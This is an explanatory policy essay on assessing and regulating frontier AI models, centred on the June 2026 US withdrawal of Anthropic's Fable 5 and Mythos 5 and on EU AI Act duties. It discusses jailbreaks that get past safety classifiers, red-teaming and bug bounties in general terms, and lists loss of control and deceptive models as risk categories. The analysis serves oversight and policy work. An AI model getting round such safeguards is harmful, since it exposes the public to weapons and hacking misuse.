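# Transparent technical risk assessment as a basis for regulating advanced AI models

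## The June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models, and the terms of the dispute

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The general public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

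A government that can block or recall a model needs a way to decide when to do so. One proposal is a transparent technical risk assessment, in which a body measures what the model can do and how well its protections hold, applies criteria it announced beforehand, and gives reasons the public can check. In June, the Commerce Department instead sent a private letter. The dispute that followed centered on questions such an assessment would have to settle, including how serious one reported flaw was and who was competent to judge it.

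The public record of the case is lopsided. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing earlier that month and had a lot to lose. Officials gave much of the government's side to reporters anonymously. Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw, does not discuss what it told the government.

### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different protections around it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) the company describes them as "two configurations" with the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. (A system card is the report in which a developer publishes its tests of a model at release; this one runs to more than 300 pages.)

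The reason for the split goes back to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, and declined to offer it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, could use it. In June those members could upgrade to Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has protections against use for hacking that Mythos 5 lacks.

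Such protections, called safeguards, keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. They include refusals that the developer trains into the model, monitoring, limits on access, and classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported on launch day that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

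Anthropic had deliberately tuned the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own account of the affair, calls these requests the "safety margin". The margin matters to the dispute because someone who gets past a classifier may have got only harmless requests through, or may have got dangerous ones through. In June the two sides disagreed about which had happened.

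Anthropic ran capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology, to find out which capabilities needed safeguards. Some of the hacking tests measure how well a model writes exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a system. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on these tests and modestly higher than Mythos Preview.

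Scores lead to decisions only when someone sets a threshold, the level of capability or risk that triggers a stated response. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It placed Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but acknowledged that the CB-2 decision was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Applying the threshold still required judgment, even though it was fixed in advance, and Anthropic made that judgment about a model it wanted to sell.

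A high score does not by itself make a model dangerous. The model's usefulness to an attacker depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools they already have. Finding a flaw that an older model would also have found provides very little uplift. A model that provides a lot of uplift may still be tolerable if safeguards keep attackers away from it. The risk that remains after accounting for safeguards is called residual risk.

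Anthropic based its case for releasing Fable 5 on the risk that remained after safeguards. It accepted that the underlying model could do serious damage in the wrong hands, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the safeguards made the risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". For Mythos 5, it relied mainly on choosing who could use the model.

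The claim about Fable 5 is true only to the extent that its safeguards work. People get past safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its developer meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them, such as a wide range of hacking tasks. Before the release, outside testers in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding faults) spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without producing a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did make progress towards one in a short first attempt.

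Anthropic warned at launch that it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but the UK government, which has no part in the dispute, reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system the institute had tested remained open to some form of bypass. A regulator therefore needs to know how much a particular jailbreak unlocks, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed scale for measuring that.

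### From release to restoration

On 2 June, a week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily share frontier models with the government before releasing them. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company told officials several times that Fable 5 was coming and that they did not object. Only one source, another unnamed person close to Anthropic, says the government approved the release. That person told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had also worked with the company on testing Fable 5.

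Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as part of the same dispute. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, denied any connection.

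The trigger was a report by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a tester of its models. Its researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Axios' sources say instead that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

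Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes, and received no details of the threat.

Sacks gave his version on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's attitude, while a source close to Anthropic denies that it ever refused to fix anything. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export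 controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico quote from another official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Both sides agree that Fable 5 was still running that afternoon, after the administration had asked for its removal.

The letter, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented. Under US export rules, giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's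 foreign staff. Both models were off by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

That night the company publicly objected that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers went to Washington for talks, which had produced no agreement by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan.

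Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, meaning organisations that may use a restricted model before, or instead of, the general public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

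The version with fewer safeguards thus came back before the version with more, because the government had changed what it was relying on. For Mythos 5, it relied on the list of users, which a jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers did not affect. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports from a copy of the letter that Lutnick kept the power to alter the list "at any time".

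On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He referred to an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

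If CAISI thought the same of the old safeguards, the case for the original order looks weaker. But this is Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers concluded, and the government gave no comparable account. On the day officials lifted the restrictions, it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded them, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted.

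Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed readmitting the other Glasswing partners. Anthropic has since released successors to both, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and rated their overall hacking ability the strongest of any model it had released.

### The question and three answers to it

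While the models were still unavailable, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked which technical evaluations the department had used and who took part in them, whether other models on the market had the same ability, whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the concern, and what would get the order lifted.

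In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, partly explained the basis for the order to a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis itself, Kessler said that the department keeps that function at CAISI. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said that no such review had been needed.

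Kessler's testimony establishes that the government claims to have had an evaluation, but it gives outsiders no way to judge the evaluation's quality. CAISI was unlikely to provide one, since administration officials had reportedly told it in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

The members' questions all concern what evidence a government should need to restrict a model, who should judge that evidence, and who should see it. None of this was settled in June. The relevant evidence could have been the power of the underlying model, or only what the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had. Anthropic, Amazon and the government had each reached a different judgment. The people who lost access saw little beyond what Anthropic chose to publish and what reporters learned from their sources.

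There are three main ways to assess the risk of an advanced AI model. The first is a public technical assessment set in law, which is close to what Anthropic asked for on the night of the shutdown. A statute would specify who tests a model, by what criteria, and what reasons the government must publish before restricting it. The second is a national-security assessment, in which officials with access to secret intelligence would weigh the danger case by case and could act on evidence they did not disclose. The third is self-assessment, in which developers would test their own models against their own thresholds, publish the results, and decide for themselves whether to release the models.

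## The case for a public technical assessment set in law

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block a model, but called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the Commerce Department's order did not follow those principles.

The company had only recently come to want binding rules. Until 2026 it mostly campaigned for laws that make developers publish their safety procedures and test results, which several US states have passed. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that he waited because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. He feared that a detailed law would impose useless paperwork and miss the real risks. He decided it was time for binding rules because of the risk that Claude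 Mythos Preview posed to the financial system and critical infrastructure.

He now wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A frontier model would undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse its release if it did not meet a high safety standard. AI testing is less mature than this comparison suggests. Aircraft inspectors work to engineering standards that decades of accident investigation have refined. The *Advanced AI Framework*, the legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, concedes that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline.

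### What the four conditions rule out

Anthropic listed its four conditions in one sentence and did not define them, but the framework shows what the company has in mind.

A transparent assessment cannot rest on secret grounds. Under the framework, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. Outsiders should be able to follow most of its reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. The developer could redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but would have to say what kind of material it had removed. These duties fall on developers and on the evaluators who check them. The framework does not require the government to publish its own reasons, which would come out mainly if it had to defend a decision in court. This omission is odd, because the complaint in June was about the government's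 silence.

Fairness rules out treating one developer worse than another for reasons unrelated to its models. Anthropic would require the regulator to hold all equally capable models to the same standard. The company had an obvious interest in this condition, given its quarrel with the Pentagon. But it also said that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. If that is right, the government either had a standard that almost no new model could meet or applied it to only one company. However, Anthropic compared the models itself, and a fair process would have had someone else do so.

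Under a clear process, developers know the standard in advance. The framework does this by listing the only grounds on which a regulator may act. By Anthropic's account, the June letter did not name any test that Fable 5 had failed, so the company could not tell what result would have kept the model online.

The last condition, that decisions be grounded in technical facts, rules out decisions based on an unchecked report or a company's attitude. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Under this condition, an independent tester would have repeated the demonstration on Fable 5 and rival models before anyone signed an order. A refusal to fix a fault, like the one officials alleged in June, would count against a developer only after someone had established how serious the fault was.

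Anthropic also asked for a statute, and none existed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a short summary of the framework, describes the blocking power Anthropic wants as going beyond current law and the bills then in Congress. An official who believed on 12 June that the danger was urgent therefore had no statutory process to follow, and could only try persuasion or use a power that Congress had written for another purpose. The June order is at least as strong evidence of the problems caused by having no statute as it is of bad faith by anyone involved.

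If developers know the test in advance, they can run it themselves before release and fix what fails, so a power to block models improves safeguards even on models the government never blocks. If that power has no stated criteria, developers don't know what to fix. Their best protection is then to stay on good terms with officials, which does nothing for safety. Businesses that build on a model also need some idea of what could make it unavailable, and Fable 5's users had at most a few hours' warning.

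Public trust also depends on the conditions. In June, outsiders had no reason to trust either side without evidence. Amodei himself has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). When a decision to withdraw or restore a model is published with its evidence, sceptics can check that evidence instead of choosing whom to believe.

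The conditions can conflict, because rules clear enough to apply without argument go out of date. The framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps in a computer), a number anyone can check against a developer's records. But Anthropic acknowledges that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense. A capability threshold would follow the technical facts more closely but leave more room for dispute.

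### The law that Anthropic proposes

The framework also applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Exempting small firms partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, which is that Anthropic wants rules its rivals would struggle to meet. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people make this accusation. The framework covers four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse.

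Every covered developer would test its own models and also engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the model as deployed, even with its safeguards.

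The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency and suggests combining them. One would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Another would require it to sue, except when catastrophe was imminent. In that case, a restriction could take effect immediately but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

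With those restraints in place, the agency probably could not have ordered the June withdrawal. Anthropic had published a system card, and outside testers had tried the model. However alarming officials found Amazon's report, it would not have been enough unless the developer or an evaluator concluded that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. People who think the order was a mistake will count this in the framework's favour, while those who think officials were right to move fast will object that the regulator has to wait for someone else's judgment.

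The framework also would not require developers to report a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. They would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition covers only stolen or tampered model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. The framework therefore covers what happens around a release in much more detail than a flaw found three days later. A statute could close this gap by making serious jailbreaks reportable and setting a short deadline for retesting.

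Another weakness is that the framework gives no figure or scale for "significant risk." The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, warned that such terms must be defined for a rule to be enforceable. It also pointed out that the plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would hold only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Any law that relies on testers would have the same problem while there are too few of them, and Anthropic says that a mature body of independent evaluators does not exist.

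In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and sketched legislation with five elements: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". The first two restate the June proposal. The third would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, which Anthropic had already begun to do voluntarily.

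The fourth and fifth elements concern how fast developers build successive models, which goes beyond whether a given model is safe to release. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the speed limit would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A lawmaker could accept the case for assessment and reject the case for slowing down, or the reverse. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton thinks its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist.

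### The steps of an assessment

None of these proposals explains in detail how an assessor should use test results to reach a decision. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, divides the work in a model safety framework into identifying risks, analysing them, and deciding whether to accept them. In practice each part involves several steps, and the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how most of them were applied to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic carried out that assessment under its own voluntary policy, so it illustrates the method without the legal requirement.

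An assessor begins by describing who might cause what harm, and how, because this determines which tests matter. Anthropic's two thresholds describe different attackers. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team that lacks the expertise to develop a new weapon do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The first attacker needs instruction and troubleshooting, the second needs original scientific judgment, and a model might provide only one of these.

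The assessor then tests the capability and must make a serious effort to draw it out, because a model that refuses to answer or is poorly prompted will look weaker than it is. Anthropic ran many of its tests on a version of Mythos 5 trained without the usual refusals, and in one exercise it paired biologists with people who were expert at using language models. It also set benchmarks for individual tests in advance. On a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.56, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80. Another test measured whether it could design DNA that evades the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. It succeeded on at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens, while the lowest level of concern required success for all ten.

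One of these results is far above its benchmark, another is far below, and the two virology tasks are split. No formula combines them into a verdict. Anthropic still treated the model as having reached CB-1. It wrote that, given the model's general strength, this was the default unless compelling evidence pointed the other way. It stated no such default for CB-2. When tests disagree, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof, so a clear law would have to assign that burden.

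The most striking evidence on CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, six teams is a very small sample, and the time saved is an estimate because no team worked without the model.

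Next, the assessor tests the safeguards, which is a separate task from testing the model. Anthropic could not rule out jailbreaks of Fable 5, so it aimed to make them narrow or hard to find, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It began keeping customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring. A useful test therefore measures how much a jailbreak unlocks, how many hours it took to find, and how soon the developer noticed it.

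Whether testing finds a safeguard's flaws also depends on who or what does the testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an attempt to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers as all its bug bounty participants combined. In October the company announced that an automated system had met the goal. Attackers can automate too, so a safeguard that withstood human testers in the spring may need testing again by the autumn.

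To estimate uplift, the assessor compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. In Anthropic's chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical agent with the model, three worked with only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. The model gave a significant advantage, and overall uplift clustered at a moderate level. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result. In Anthropic's biology trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the trial cannot measure how much the model helped.

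The next step is to judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place and compare it with a threshold announced beforehand. The system card departs from this ideal because CB-1 and CB-2 are thresholds of capability. They determine which protections Anthropic applies. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it announced no limit for that risk. It called the CB-1 risk low but not negligible, and the CB-2 risk "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty. A reader cannot tell from this how high the risk would have had to be to stop the release.

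Anthropic acknowledged that the CB-2 judgment was close. As evidence that the model could substitute for experts, it cited the crop exercise, a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, and the opinion of several specialists that the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. However, reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it carried out plans even after noticing errors in them. Anthropic also could not test the biological designs in a laboratory. It added that, in its experience, models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and getting the best out of them takes a lot of skill. It concluded that the model was near the threshold but had not crossed it.

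Another assessor could have read the same evidence and put the model above the line. The evidence for doing so is mostly measurements, though small ones, while part of the case against is Anthropic's general impression of how models behave outside tests. Although Anthropic put the model below the line, it thought the model might already replace top experts in a few areas, so it gave Fable 5 extra classifiers for frontier biology and planned to limit the full capability to vetted users. This was prudent, but it means the threshold had less influence on Anthropic's decisions than its definition suggests.

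Outsiders can make such criticisms only if the assessment is published. Anthropic set out the evidence on both sides and also disclosed a danger that no classifier addresses. It wrote that a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not think that states were giving priority to such attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Three days later, Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter as the reason for restricting both models. A public assessment could have tested that reason against the company's admission and examined whether shutting out ordinary foreign users helps prevent theft.

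Finally, those affected must be able to challenge the decision, and the assessor must revisit it when the facts change. Anthropic proposes fast-track court review for developers, but no similar route for customers or for members of the public who think a regulator has been too lenient. The facts can change quickly. Within two days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic altered a classifier meant to block use of the model to develop rival AI systems, and had to revise the system card. A new jailbreak weakens the case for a model. A better classifier strengthens it, and a rival's release of an equally capable model may do so too, because it lowers the first model's uplift.

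Anthropic can also change the thresholds. The version of its policy that governed the June assessment took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the release, and another followed on 8 July. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, and a revision may leave the weapons thresholds unchanged. But announcing limits in advance is a weaker commitment when the company can rewrite them between one model and the next. A statute would give that power to a legislature or a regulator, though badly drawn thresholds would then take longer to correct.

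### Residual risk in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that people make 10,000 dangerous attempts a year to use a model for some kind of attack, and that safeguards stop 99% of them, leaving 100. Suppose also that an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with other tools and 0.5% of the time with the model's help, so the model raises the success rate by 0.4 percentage points.

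Added successes = attempts × share that gets through × rise in the success rate

With safeguards, this is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004, or 0.4 successful attacks a year, about two every five years. Without them, it is 10,000 × 0.004, or 40 a year. The calculation assumes that attackers whom the safeguards stop go back to their other tools, so the 0.4 is in addition to the ten attacks a year that would succeed even if the model did not exist.

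| Input | Invented value | How an assessor could arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts a year | 10,000 | Partly from records of flagged requests, otherwise a forecast |
| Share that safeguards stop | 99% | Attack the safeguards and count, then guess about methods nobody has tried |
| Success rate with other tools | 0.1% | Expert judgment from past attacks, which may be few |
| Success rate with the model | 0.5% | Uplift trials on substitute tasks, then judgment about real attacks |
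| Highest acceptable number of added successes | None given | A political choice |

The share of attempts that safeguards stop is the easiest of these inputs to measure, and the result is very sensitive to it. If safeguards stop 95% of attempts instead of 99%, 500 get through and the model adds 2 successes a year, five times as many. A universal jailbreak that spread online and cut the share stopped to 50% would raise the added successes to 20 a year. The 99% that Anthropic reported for its new classifier in June can't be used for this input, because it applies to only one known technique.

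What counts as an attempt also matters. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring and closing accounts limit the number of tries, so they can matter as much as the classifier.

The formula also implicitly assumes that attackers who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than the rest, but they probably are. If the model raises the success rate of those 100 from 1% to 5%, it adds 4 successes a year, ten times the original answer, even though the safeguards stop as many attempts as before. A state that steals the weights never encounters the safeguards, so an assessor would have to count its attempts separately.

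The success rates for the rarest and worst attacks are little better than informed guesses. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack, and too few real ones have occurred to give a reliable rate. An honest assessment would publish a range, perhaps from 0.04 to 4 in this example, and identify the inputs responsible for most of the spread. How far current tests can narrow that range is a large, separate question, but even a wide range gives critics a specific estimate to dispute, which Anthropic's "low" does not.

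Even if everyone agreed on 0.4, they would still have to decide whether that is too many. A limit of one added success a year would allow the model and a limit of 0.1 would block it, and no experiment can show which limit is right. The answer depends on what a success means, since thefts of customer records and releases of a lethal virus call for very different limits. It also depends on what people would lose without the model, including the defenders who use it to find and repair software flaws. Stricter safeguards that stopped 99.9% of attempts would cut the figure to 0.04, but they would probably also block many more harmless requests.

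Amodei writes that the risks can never be zero but that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Even if Amodei is right, somebody has to decide how small is small enough, and biologists and software engineers have no special authority on that. The framework uses the phrase "significant risk", which would leave the decision to whichever evaluator, agency or court first had to interpret it. Congress could instead write a limit into the law, and its members would then have to publicly defend the number of attacks they were prepared to accept.

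## Laws that already require developers to assess risk and publish

Some laws already require parts of this assessment. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess the dangers of their most advanced models and take steps to reduce them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage such risks. Only the EU law lets a government stop a release. The two state laws rely on disclosure, so a developer can release any model if it publishes the required information and keeps the commitments it has published.

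### What EU law asks of a developer

The AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Roughly, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows four of these duties. Developers must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it. They must also assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules), and keep the model and its hardware secure.

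The duties took effect in August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no grace period, assuming its training used enough computing to fall under the rules.

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a risk, but a Code of Practice finished in July 2025 does. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must still show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means.

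Signatories first write a framework describing how they will keep systemic risks acceptable. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and large-scale harmful manipulation. They must also look for other dangers specific to the model. For each danger, they gather evidence, test the model, work out how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), this will often require methods that are "at least the state of the art". However, the estimate can be in words instead of numbers, so a verdict like Anthropic's "low" would be acceptable in form.

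The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code requires the developer to define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and to include at least one tier that none of its models has reached. The developer must explain why it considers a given tier acceptable and leave a margin for error. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not release the model.

This requirement can block a release, but the developer judges whether its own model meets it. The Code does not set a maximum level of risk, so two signatories could choose different limits and both comply. European lawmakers have therefore let companies decide first how many attacks are acceptable, and the Commission can challenge their decisions.

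Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains that the developer should complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market. The developer sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model, normally by the day of release. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if new facts seriously weaken the case for release. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found could be such a fact. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

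The technical assessment that EU law requires is mostly for officials to read, and the public gets much less. The Act requires developers to publish only a summary of their training data, while the Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk. Under the Code, developers also publish summaries of their framework and model report, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive material. A company could comply with a far shorter document than the system card Anthropic published in June.

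Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for risk within the company into four jobs, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Oversight belongs to the board or a similar supervisory body. The executives who run research and products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run the business that produces the risk. Assurance typically falls to internal auditors, who tell the board whether the arrangement works. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture".

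Commitment 8 partly addresses the worry that Anthropic judged the CB-2 threshold for a model it wanted to sell. Some of the people checking such a judgment would not be responsible for launching a product, although they would still work for a company that wanted to launch one.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For a year, the Commission could not enforce these requirements. It gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported shortly beforehand. The June dispute over Fable 5 fell within that year, so the Commission could not have compelled Anthropic to act even if it had shared Washington's concern.

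The main powers are in *Article 92* (evaluating models), *Article 93* (restricting them), and *Article 101* (fines), all set out on the European Commission's website.

The AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can prompt such an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the model's weights and source code, and as much access as the company's own employees have, or more. Officials can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluators. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

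That is much more than CAISI could demand of an American developer under the voluntary order of June 2026. Whether the Commission can use it fully depends on its staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had 140 people earlier in the year, 40 of whom worked on safety.

The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request risks a large fine. Oddly, Article 93 requires less evidence for a recall than for the milder step of requesting better safeguards against a systemic risk. Before the Commission requests safeguards, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well require more for a recall, since EU law generally requires official measures to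 be proportionate.

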